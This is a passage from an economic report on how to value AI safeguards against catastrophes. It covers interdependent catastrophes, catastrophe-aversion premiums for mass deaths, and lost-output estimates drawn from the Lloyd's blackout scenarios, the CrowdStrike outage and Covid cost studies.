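Governments might also pay to prevent catastrophes unrelated to AI. An ordinary cost-benefit test evaluates each project separately, which works when projects are small compared with the economy. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this approach can fail when projects are large.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up a share of its consumption both today and at that date. Relative risk aversion is again 2. If only one catastrophe threatened, society would give up as much as 33% to prevent it. If the other will still happen, the figure rises to 40%, because people expect to be poorer and so value what they have left more highly. Society would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% obtained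 by adding the 40% for each.

Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worth doing on its own, since its value of 40% exceeds its cost. But once society has paid for one, preventing the other is worth only a third of remaining consumption, which is less than the cost, so the best policy is to prevent exactly one.

Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule for catastrophes that strike at random, which they summarise as "benefits add, costs multiply". For each catastrophe, let w be the share of consumption society would give up to prevent it and τ the share that prevention costs. With relative risk aversion of 2, the benefit and cost in terms of utility are

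B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

In one of their examples, preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the second and third scores highest, at 1.41, so an official who began with the most valuable project would miss the best combination.

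Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers: a "mega-virus", climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each one is worth more than it costs, but society should prevent only five of them if relative risk aversion is 2, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. If it is 4, society should prevent four, including climate change, because greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare but severe losses. They call their inputs speculative, and the example is more useful for showing how much the results depend on risk aversion than for its ranking of the dangers.

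This interdependence raises the benefits an AI safeguard needs to justify its cost. If society had prevented the five catastrophes recommended at a risk aversion of 2, a small additional safeguard would need benefits of about 1.5 times its cost, with the benefits measured before any prevention. At a risk aversion of 4, it would need about 4.8 times its cost. A measure worth 20 times its cost would meet both thresholds, but the invented $6 billion safeguard, with benefits of $7.4 billion at a 3% discount rate, would meet neither. Governments have not prevented these catastrophes, so for now an AI safeguard competes more with planned prevention than with prevention already being funded.

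Dangers can also overlap. Martin and Pindyck point out that a policy against nuclear terrorism might prevent some bioterrorism too, so they treat the affected part of both dangers as one catastrophe. The same approach would suit a rule that stops AI models from helping people make pathogens. If one office counted the rule's benefits under AI and another under bioterrorism, the government would count the same lives twice.

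### Lost lives and lost consumption

Nearly all of the 2015 analysis measures catastrophes by the consumption they destroy. To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck treated a given chance of dying as equivalent to a fall in consumption five times as large. Their 2019 paper replaces this rough conversion with a formula. If a catastrophe kills a fraction φ of the population and the VSL is s times lifetime consumption, the loss of welfare is the same as if everyone's consumption fell by

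φ_c = 1 − [1 + (η − 1)sφ]^(1/(1−η))

When η is 2, this simplifies to sφ ÷ (1 + sφ), which is the payment formula again. If s is 7, a catastrophe that kills 5% of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption when η is 2, and a 21% fall when η is 4. Simply multiplying 5% by 7 would give 35%.

The formula is less believable when η is high. With η at 4 and s at 7, death is equivalent to losing about 64% of consumption, which implies that a person left with a third of their normal consumption would be better off dead. Martin and Pindyck observe that most people would far prefer living on a quarter of their normal consumption to dying. Setting η at 2 avoids this problem, because death is then equivalent to losing 88%. A VSL taken from small risks is hard to combine with a high aversion to large losses in one simple utility function, and an analyst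 who needs both should be wary of the results for very large risks.

Martin and Pindyck then estimate how much Americans should be willing to pay each year, permanently, to eliminate major pandemics. In their cautious case, a pandemic occurs once every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With η at 3, eliminating major pandemics is worth around 10% of annual consumption. The value rises to 18% if pandemics are twice as frequent and recessions also do more damage over time.

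More than a third of the 10% comes from the separate threat of deep recessions, which makes people value what they have more highly. An analyst who priced pandemics and recessions each as if the other did not exist would therefore undervalue preventing either one.

These estimates still rest on the VSL, which Martin and Pindyck think is too high for mass deaths, so they also try lowering s from 7 to 2 or 3. Eliminating pandemics is then worth 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion that year. The scaling objection can therefore remove half or more of the estimated benefit, but the case for spending more is still strong if the money would reduce the risk. Martin and Pindyck cite studies suggesting that preventing pandemics would cost far less than they estimate it is worth.

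Their model also assumes that pandemics kill people without making the survivors poorer, and that recessions only make people poorer. The 1918 influenza fits that assumption reasonably well, but the covid pandemic, which began the year after the paper appeared, cut output sharply while killing a much smaller share of the population. An AI-assisted attack could kill people and shut down the survivors' power and food supplies at the same time.

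## Whether deaths in a single event should count for more

An analyst who multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a million deaths in one epidemic the same value as a million deaths in separate accidents. Many people feel the epidemic is worse. If they are right, the analyst should add a catastrophe-aversion premium, which gives each death extra weight when many people die in one event.

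Suppose 100 people face one of two dangers. In the first, each has a 1% risk of dying, independent of what happens to the others. In the second, there is a 1% chance that all 100 die together, and otherwise nobody dies. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and each person's risk is the same. But with independent risks there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, a 26% chance that two or more people do, and practically no chance that everyone does.

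Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call a shared risk more catastrophic than independent risks with the same average death toll, because its possible death tolls are more spread out. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the independent risks, and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the shared one. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between them because it uses only the average.

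### Fairness and catastrophe aversion

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for sharing risks equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose an official can either leave one person with a 20% risk of dying and another with none, or give each of them an independent 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases:

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
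|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears the whole risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each bears half | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Sharing the risk is fairer, but it creates a 1% chance that both people die. If an official judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and still prefers to share the risk, the extra 1% chance of no deaths must outweigh the 1% chance of two. The second death therefore counts for less than the first. Keeney proved that an official who prefers equal risks in this way must be "risk-prone" over deaths in general, meaning that they prefer a gamble with a given average toll to the same toll for certain. In the example with 100 people, such an official would choose the shared danger.

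The proof depends on people's risks being independent, which they are not in an epidemic. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) say in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes. They work out when a closer link between two people's risks makes a danger more catastrophic. Each of the 100 people faces a 1% risk under either option, so an official who values equal risks for their own sake has no reason to prefer one.

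People may also care about fairness in how things turn out. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective but not which one. Each has a 25% chance of dying, however they split up. Flying separately guarantees that one dies and three grieve, while flying together gives a 75% chance that nobody dies and a 25% chance that all four do, leaving nobody in the family to grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together. The American president and vice-president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them alive. In both cases the reason is how the deaths would affect the survivors.

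Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a measure of social welfare that can express either attitude. If u_i is 1 when person i lives and 0 when that person dies, welfare is

W = E[(1 − (1 − εu_1)(1 − εu_2)…(1 − εu_N)) ÷ ε]

W is 1 − ε/2 if a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, and 1 if it decides which one of them dies. A positive ε therefore means catastrophe aversion, and a negative ε means catastrophe acceptance.

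When ε is positive, each further death counts 1/(1 − ε) times as much as the one before. This effect compounds, growing slowly at first and then very fast. If ε is one billionth and the world has 8 billion people, each death in an event that kills a million counts about 0.05% more, on average, than an isolated death. In an event that kills 5 billion, each death counts about 29 times as much, on average, as an isolated one.

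Ordinary economic behaviour doesn't reveal the right value of ε. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares the usual way of adding up welfare over time with a multiplicative model that has more risk aversion. At a given interest rate, both models can reproduce the same economy as long as pollution does no harm, so an analyst who sees only that economy can't tell which attitude its people have towards collapse.

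### Weighting deaths by the size of the event

A simpler method counts n deaths in one event as n^a deaths. The exponent a is 1 for a neutral analyst, above 1 for a catastrophe-averse one and below 1 for a catastrophe-accepting one. Rheinberger and Treich describe a proposal to multiply the weighted number of deaths by the VSL, which turns the attitude into money. Small changes in the exponent have large effects:

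| Deaths in one event | a = 0.84 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 100 | 158 | 251 |
| 1 million | 110,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 16 million |
| 5 billion | 140 million | 5 billion | 47 billion | 435 billion |

With a VSL of $10 million and a 7% discount rate, the hypothetical safeguard against an epidemic costs $6 billion but has a benefit of only $5.1 billion, so it fails the cost-benefit test. Applying an exponent of 1.1 to the number of deaths raises the benefit to about $20 billion, and an exponent of 1.2 raises it to about $81 billion. An exponent of 0.84 lowers it to less than $0.6 billion. None of the official VSLs or discount rates changes the result by nearly as much.

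The exponent also makes the result depend on what counts as one event. If a is 1.2, a million deaths in one epidemic count as 16 million, but ten outbreaks that each kill 100,000 people count as 10 million in total. If someone released the same engineered pathogen in ten cities, the analyst would have to decide whether that was one event or ten. When a is 1, the total is the same either way.

A premium can lead the official to choose an option that is worse for everybody. With a at 1.2, a 1% chance that all 100 people die has a weighted toll of 0.01 × 251, or 2.51. If each person instead faced an independent 2% risk, the weighted toll would be 2.44. The official would therefore double each person's risk of dying to avoid a 1% chance that they all die together. People who cared only about their own survival would all object.

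Rheinberger and Treich note that welfare measures sensitive to catastrophe can conflict with unanimous preferences in this way. Under these measures, the value of protecting one group can also depend on how well off unaffected people are, which many scholars find hard to accept.

### Surveys about large and small accidents

Surveys give little support for an exponent above 1. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to others' lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

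Some of the most detailed evidence comes from British railways. After a fire killed 31 people at King's Cross Underground station in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how its passengers valued safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes questioned 30 small groups of passengers in 1994. They asked 222 people whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% agreed and 67% disagreed.

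Rheinberger and Treich describe the 67% as people who thought separate accidents were worse, but someone who thought separate accidents and a single large one were equally bad would also have disagreed. A second question separated these groups. When asked to choose between two safety schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, 46% preferred the scheme that prevented small accidents, 23% preferred the one that prevented large accidents, and 31% thought the schemes were equally good.

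The researchers then varied the number of deaths prevented until each person considered the schemes equally good. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided that a simple average of ratios was misleading. If half a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the group is evenly split, but the average ratio is 1.25 whether the analyst divides A by B or B by A. A method that avoids this problem lowered the result to 0.79.

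Participants doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, whose causes are unique and hard to predict, and this may explain some of the gap. They were told that both schemes would prevent the same number of deaths, but those who didn't believe this would have favoured the scheme for small accidents for a reason unrelated to the value of a life.

Even a recent disaster did little to change opinions. In a 1998 study of 130 people, 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, researchers asked another 150 people, and 23% thought so. However, two larger surveys in 2006, with about 3,000 participants in total, found a small premium. A death in a large collision counted 1.18 times as much as a single death in a train accident, and a death in a tunnel fire counted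 1.11 times as much.

These accidents killed dozens of people at most, so they are weak evidence about events that kill millions. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested larger numbers, offering participants choices involving 100 to 100,000 deaths. At least 70% preferred a gamble to a certain loss with the same average number of deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used examples with up to 200 million deaths, and Rheinberger and Treich class those results as catastrophe acceptance too. Sunstein himself favours giving catastrophes extra weight. He argues that a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people deserves priority over the certain loss of 200, and worries that people neglect the catastrophic risk because its probability is so low.

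The wording of a question can change which option most people choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain result, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A later study described both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain result.

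The evidence for catastrophe aversion is thinner. In a reply to Keeney also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person out of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each of the 100. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, the option that rules out more than one death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks. A study of 22 senior French officials found strong aversion to catastrophes, but the officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about the demands of their jobs. A survey about nuclear power, with 4,000 to 20,000 possible deaths, also found aversion.

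The exponent of 0.84 in the table comes from Rheinberger's study of road accidents, whose scenarios involved one to six deaths a year. The study provides no evidence that the exponent holds for a million deaths.

The psychologist Paul Slovic suggests that large numbers carry so little weight because people can't feel the loss of life in proportion to its size. He and his colleagues call this "psychophysical numbing". In one of their experiments, saving a given number of lives seemed less valuable when more people were in danger. Numbing would explain why an accident that kills 1,000 people can seem less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100.

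If numbing is a failure of perception, officials shouldn't build it into policy. VSL researchers already distrust survey answers that vary too little with the size of the risk, and by the same standard an exponent of 0.84 reflects a fault in the answers. Correcting that fault would raise the exponent to 1, but would give no reason to set it above 1.

### Higher values for dreaded deaths

People may also fear some causes of death more than others, regardless of how many die at once. Kip Viscusi asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between policies that would prevent deaths from different causes. They valued preventing deaths from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing deaths from natural disasters, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*.

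Terrorist attacks and natural disasters can both kill many people at once, so the number of victims is unlikely to explain the difference. Viscusi's participants also valued preventing terrorism deaths about as highly as preventing traffic deaths, which mostly happen one or a few at a time. If people placed a much higher value on preventing mass deaths, they should have valued preventing terrorism deaths well above preventing traffic deaths. However, traffic accidents are a greater danger to the participants, which may have raised the value they placed on preventing traffic deaths.

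*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) starts from an average VSL of about $6.5 million and suggests that the right value for terrorism might be twice as high. It argues that people may see terrorism as more dreadful, more uncertain and less controllable than the workplace dangers behind many VSL estimates. The adjustment would be the same whether a victim died alone in an attack or with thousands of others, so it is not a catastrophe-aversion premium.

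An AI-assisted attack would share most of the features that Robinson and colleagues describe, but the British research is a reason to be careful with the doubling. Passengers dreaded dying in a train accident much more than dying on the road, yet this had little effect on what they would pay for safer trains. Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest that the lower risk of a rail accident may cancel out the dread.

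Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended valuing deaths from cancer at twice the usual amount. But cancer usually involves a long illness before death, and people may not separate their fear of the illness from their fear of dying. An analyst who doubles the value of the death and also adds a sum for the illness could count the suffering twice.

### Premiums in safety rules

Some safety rules include a premium even though the surveys mostly don't support one. Several European countries limit how often an accident of a given size may happen. Regulators draw a line on a graph that sets the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths:

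maximum frequency = k ÷ n^γ

Here k sets the overall strictness of the rule, and γ determines how quickly it tightens as the number of deaths rises. Suppose the limit for accidents that kill at least ten people is once in 10,000 years. If γ is 1, the limit for accidents that kill at least 1,000 is once in a million years. If γ is 2, the limit tightens with the square of the number of deaths, to once in 100 million years. Any γ above 1 represents catastrophe aversion.

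Such lines work badly for catastrophes on the scale of an engineered epidemic. With γ at 2, the same line would allow an event that kills a million people at most once in 100 trillion years, and no developer could show that it met that limit. Rheinberger and Treich object that the lines lack a sound theoretical basis. The verdict depends only on the point where an activity's risk is highest relative to the limit. A plant that slightly exceeds the line at one point fails, even if it can be expected to kill fewer people than a plant that passes by staying just below the line everywhere.

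Another rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to the expected number of deaths. The standard deviation is about 1 for the 100 people with independent risks and about 10 for the shared danger. If the multiple is 2, the independent risks score about 3 and the shared danger scores about 21, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

British Rail added its premium directly to the value of a life. From 1994 it used the road-safety figure of £715,330 for accidents such as a single death on a platform, where passengers had some control over the risk. It used £2 million, or 2.8 times as much, when a danger affected many people who had little control over it, or when the risk was already high. The multiplier came from the judgement of experienced decision-makers and combined six considerations, including dread, the potential for catastrophe and the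 blame the railway would receive. The rail industry dropped the higher figure in 2003, after the surveys showed that passengers didn't share the experts' view.

A premium remained in another part of British practice. Since a 1949 court ruling about a death in a coal mine, the usual legal test has required safety improvements unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Under the railway inspectorate's rule of thumb, the limit on costs was one to two times the benefits when individual risk was low and wider harm to society was unlikely, three times if there was some risk of wider harm, and up to ten times if individual risk was high. The possibility of wider harm could therefore raise the amount a railway had to spend by 50% to 200%.

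Jones-Lee and Spackman found this approach still in use in 2013 and would replace it with an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The money values for preventing a death had risen about fortyfold after inflation since the 1950s and had come to reflect what the public would pay, so an extra multiplier is harder to justify than it was in 1949.

### Separate losses and double counting

The harms usually cited to justify a premium are real, but an analyst can estimate most of them separately. If the premium already includes them, adding those estimates counts the harms twice.

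Social collapse is the clearest example of a harm that can be counted twice. When an epidemic kills a million people, the survivors may also lose jobs, supplies and public services. At $10 million each, the deaths come to $10 trillion. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.1 brings this to about $40 trillion, an increase of roughly a year of American output. If the disruption costs the survivors $5 trillion, the total without the exponent is $15 trillion. An analyst who applies the exponent and then adds the disruption gets $45 trillion, which counts the disruption twice if the exponent was meant to cover it.

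The number of deaths is also a poor guide to the disruption. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid might cost trillions but kill few people, so the exponent would add almost nothing. An illness that mainly kills retired people would receive the full premium even if production hardly fell. Estimating lost output directly can distinguish between these cases.

Lost capacity to recover is a better argument, because the damage per death can rise with the size of the disaster. Hospitals run out of beds, and a country that loses most of its electrical engineers can't easily restart its power stations. But analysts should count patients who die for lack of a bed in the death toll, and years without reliable power in lost output. If society never recovers, the loss of future generations is a further harm, and analysts should state whether they include it. A model of recovery can show where the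 damage starts to accelerate, while a fixed exponent makes it accelerate at the same rate from the second death onwards.

Large disasters can also overwhelm the institutions that are supposed to prevent them. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a company may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a major accident, which weakens its incentive to avoid one. Courts and insurers might not survive an extreme event. These are good reasons for governments to regulate dangerous activities in advance or require insurance, but they don't justify placing a higher value on each death.

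Dread can harm people before a disaster, after it, or even if it never happens, and they may be willing to pay for relief. But a safeguard relieves dread only if people know about it and trust it. An analyst can value the dread itself, using evidence about how many people feel it and for how long.

Fear also changes behaviour. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, found that Americans flew less after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that traffic on interstate highways increased for a year. Driving is more dangerous than flying, so some people probably died because they drove instead of flying. Those deaths are part of the cost of the attacks and can be valued at the ordinary VSL. Doubling the value of the original deaths to allow for dread and then adding the road deaths risks counting the same harm twice.

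Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, valued the extinction of 12 billion people in 2100 at $336 quadrillion. He used a VSL of $28 million, which he had raised to reflect the horror of extinction. That is about 3.5 times the $8 million that the EPA was using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, and is equivalent to applying an exponent of about 1.05 to the 12 billion deaths. Nobody would be left to feel horror after an extinction, so the extra money has to represent fear beforehand, the loss of future generations, or a belief that the deaths are worse because they happen together.

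Only that last belief requires a premium, and it is hard to justify by what each victim loses. A person who dies in an epidemic loses no more because a million others die too. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether people are catastrophe-averse or should be. Until someone makes a stronger case for a premium, the most defensible main estimate uses an exponent of 1 and adds the wider losses separately.

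A premium may still be useful as a rough substitute when an analyst has no estimate of those losses. But the analyst should say which losses the premium represents, set its size to match, and remove it once a direct estimate is available.

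## Estimates of lost output from infrastructure failure and mass death

Economists estimate lost output by comparing what the economy produces after a catastrophe with what it would otherwise have produced. Nobody can observe the second amount, so every estimate depends on a model.

### Output per day times duration

The simplest model is a multiplication:

lost output = output per day × share of the economy affected × share of its activity that stops × days

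*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack in which malware planted in American power stations destroys 50 generators on a summer day. The attack cuts power to 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington DC, and shuts down businesses responsible for 32% of national production. Half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City go without it for two weeks. The average outage across the region lasts 3.78 days.

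The American economy produced about $18 trillion in 2015, or $49 billion a day. If everything in the region stopped, the loss would be $49 billion × 0.32 × 3.78, or about $60 billion. Lloyd's used a more detailed method and estimated direct lost sales at $60.9 billion.

That agreement partly reflects errors that cancel out. Some firms have their own generators, and others make up lost work with overtime, so not all output is lost. But production doesn't resume as soon as power returns, and firms outside the region lose customers and suppliers.

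The method tends to exaggerate the losses from long disruptions, because people adapt. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* cites an early forecast that the United States would lose more than $2 trillion of output in April and May 2020. Output in all of 2020 was just under $800 billion lower than in 2019. Even after allowing for the growth that the pandemic prevented, the forecast was far too high.

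### The value of lost electricity

Analysts often estimate losses from power cuts using the value of lost load, the amount users lose for each kilowatt-hour the grid fails to deliver. It is much higher than the price of electricity. In a three-week variant of the Lloyd's scenario, customers go without 21 billion kilowatt-hours. Power companies lose $2.5 billion in revenue, or 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, while businesses lose $130 billion in sales, or about $6.20 a kilowatt-hour.

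An analyst can estimate the value of electricity to a factory from how much the factory produces with each unit. Lloyd's cites studies that put this value between $10 and $50 a kilowatt-hour for industry. Households don't use electricity to make things for sale, so researchers add up the costs of an outage, such as spoiled food, and ask people what they would pay to avoid the stress and inconvenience.

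The value of each undelivered kilowatt-hour also changes with the length of the outage. According to research cited by Lloyd's, ordinary power interruptions cost the United States about $96 billion a year, with two thirds of that from interruptions of five minutes or less. A brief cut can ruin a production run even though very little electricity goes undelivered, so the cost per kilowatt-hour is very high. In a cut that lasts for weeks, people find substitutes for some uses of electricity, but backup fuel runs out and water pumps fail. A value taken from a short outage may therefore be too high or too low for a long one.

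### Failures that spread between industries

Input-output models trace how a failure in one industry affects the others, using a table of what each industry buys from the rest:

x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)^(−1) f

Here x lists each industry's total production, f lists sales to final buyers such as households, and A gives the inputs each industry needs per dollar of production. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

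Adding up every firm's lost sales after a disaster overstates the fall in GDP. Suppose machinery makers need 40 cents of steel for each dollar of machinery, and steelmakers need 25 cents of machinery for each dollar of steel. A disaster cuts final sales of machinery by $90 million. Machinery production falls by $100 million, because steelmakers also buy $10 million less of it, and steel production falls by $40 million. The two industries lose $140 million of production, but GDP falls by only $90 million, since the price of a machine already includes the steel in it.

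Shortages also spread to the firms that use the missing goods. If suppliers fail to deliver $40 million of steel and machinery makers can't work without it, they fail to make $100 million of machinery. Electricity is a much smaller share of most firms' costs than steel is in this example, so a dollar of missing electricity can stop far more production than a dollar of missing steel.

Input-output models assume that firms need inputs in fixed proportions. That assumption is reasonable for the first days of a crisis, but over months firms switch suppliers, fuels and products. General equilibrium models allow for these changes. The analyst describes how households and firms respond to prices, chooses parameters that reproduce a normal year, and cuts the supply of something. A computer finds the prices at which supply again equals demand in every market, and the analyst compares GDP before and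 after the cut.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. A common formula for production, with every quantity measured relative to its normal level, is

Y = [0.02 × E^ρ + 0.98 × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, E is electricity, which makes up 2% of normal costs in this example, and K is everything else. If K stays the same, a cut in electricity reduces output as follows:

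| Cut in electricity | No substitution (σ = 0) | Little substitution (σ = 0.2) | Easy substitution (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 4.5% |

A little flexibility removes almost all the damage from a small cut. With a 90% cut, the economy either slows down or collapses, depending on σ. The 4.5% in the last column is hard to believe, since a country with a tenth of its electricity would struggle to keep water running. Economists usually estimate σ from ordinary price changes, so applying it to a catastrophe means extrapolating from small changes to a large one, as with the VSL.

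To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Lloyd's assumed that exports from the blacked-out area stop and that consumption and labour productivity there halve until power returns. It then compared five years of GDP with a forecast that had no attack in it:

| Generators damaged | Time until power is 90% restored | Direct lost sales | GDP lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 weeks | $61 billion | $243 billion |
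| 50 | 3 weeks | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| 100 | 4 weeks | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The total loss is four to five times the direct loss, so most of the damage happens outside the region or after power is restored. An analyst who only multiplied daily output by the number of days without power would miss that damage.

### What GDP misses and where it misleads

GDP measures what a country produces, so it does not subtract the value of property that is destroyed. If a fire destroys $50 billion of houses, GDP barely falls at first, and it rises when builders replace them, although the owners only end up where they started. An estimate of the damage should therefore include the cost of destroyed property and not count the rebuilding as a gain. For a factory, the loss is the cost of replacing it plus the production missed until the replacement is running.

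GDP excludes unpaid work. If schools close and a parent spends the day teaching a child, GDP reflects only the paid work the parent gives up. Some harms raise GDP, for example when frightened people buy bottled water and generators.

GDP also leaves out suffering and death. In the Lloyd's scenario, heat kills people in nursing homes, hospital generators fail, and a chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill. The $243 billion in lost output includes none of this harm. If each death is valued at $10 million, it would take about 24,000 deaths to match that figure. In an epidemic, the value of the deaths could easily be larger than the lost output.

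### Why persistence matters

The United States produces about $30 trillion a year. A crisis that reduces output by 10% for one year costs $3 trillion. A permanent 1% reduction costs only $300 billion a year, but its present value is $10 trillion at a 3% discount rate ($300 billion ÷ 0.03) and $4.3 trillion at 7%.

Most crises fall between these two cases. If the gap shrinks at a steady rate δ, the present value of the loss is

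loss = first year's rate of loss ÷ (r + δ)

where r is the discount rate. Suppose output is initially 10% below normal. If the gap closes at a rate of 50% a year, the loss is $5.7 trillion at a 3% discount rate. If it closes at 10% a year, the loss is $23 trillion. The first months of the two crises would look much the same, so early data say little about which total is right.

The difference is hard to see over a short time horizon. Over the five years that Lloyd's uses, a permanent 1% loss comes to just $1.5 trillion before discounting, a small part of the $10 trillion.

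### Larger scenarios and a real outage

Lloyd's and Cambridge have since modelled several worldwide disasters. Lloyd’s (2023) considered a cyberattack on a major payments system, and Lloyd’s (2024) a pandemic. A solar storm, which can damage power grids without any attacker, appears in Insurance Post's *Lloyd’s predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss*. The middle column is an average of three levels of severity, weighted by their probabilities:

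| Scenario | Least severe | Weighted average | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $9.1 trillion |
| Payments cyberattack | $2.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Pandemic | $7.3 trillion | $13.6 trillion | $41.7 trillion |

All of these are losses of world GDP over five years. The pandemic figures therefore leave out the value of the lives lost.

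For the payments attack, Lloyd's gives probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% for the three levels of severity. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of about $140 billion, but the period this covers is unclear. Lloyd's says the probabilities cover five years, yet it also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would mean about 3.3% every year. Its glossary also gives "average annual loss" as another name for expected loss. If the probabilities are annual, the expected loss per year is five times what the press release implies, and a safeguard that removed the danger would be worth five times as much.

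Real outages have been much smaller. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, and it varied by industry from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. At that overall average, a total of $5.4 billion implies that about 120 of the companies lost money.

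The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* estimates that healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, and notes that the estimate covers only lost revenue and extra expenses. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, foreign firms and the time of stranded passengers. But lost revenue can overstate lost output, because some customers bought later or from somebody else.

Insurance claims capture even less of the damage. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. In the mildest version of the grid attack, insurers pay $21.4 billion, about 9% of the lost GDP.

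### Valuing a life by lost earnings

An analyst can also put deaths on the same scale as blackouts by counting the output that the victims would have produced. Suppose a person would have produced $90,000 a year, roughly American output per head, for another 20 years. At a 3% discount rate, the loss is

$90,000 × (1 − 1.03^(−20)) ÷ 0.03 = $1.34 million

At $1.3 million in lost earnings per death, a million deaths cost $1.3 trillion. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, they cost $10 trillion, more than seven times as much. The choice of method can therefore decide whether a safeguard passes a cost-benefit test.

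The earnings figure also varies with age. It is $2.1 million for a young worker with 40 years of work left, while an epidemic that killed only pensioners would appear to cost nothing.

Lost earnings can measure the narrower financial loss that a death causes other people, if the analyst subtracts the victim's own consumption. If the worker would have consumed $60,000 of the $90,000, the loss to others is $30,000 a year, or about $450,000 over 20 years. A finance ministry might need that number to forecast tax revenue, but the number leaves out the victim's own loss.

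### Adding output and deaths for Covid-19

The best-known attempt to add the two kinds of loss is *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020). The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers forecast the pandemic's total cost to the United States in October 2020, assuming that the country would largely contain it within a year. The Institute for Progress's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) repeated the exercise with later data:

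| Loss | October 2020 forecast | April 2022 update |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $7.6 trillion | $1.3–2.4 trillion |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3–6.5 trillion |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8–2.9 trillion |
| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | $2.3–6.3 trillion |
| Lost schooling | Not counted | $0.8–1.7 trillion |
| Resources and tax distortions from relief | Not counted | $1.0–1.9 trillion |
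| Total | $16.1 trillion | $10–22 trillion |

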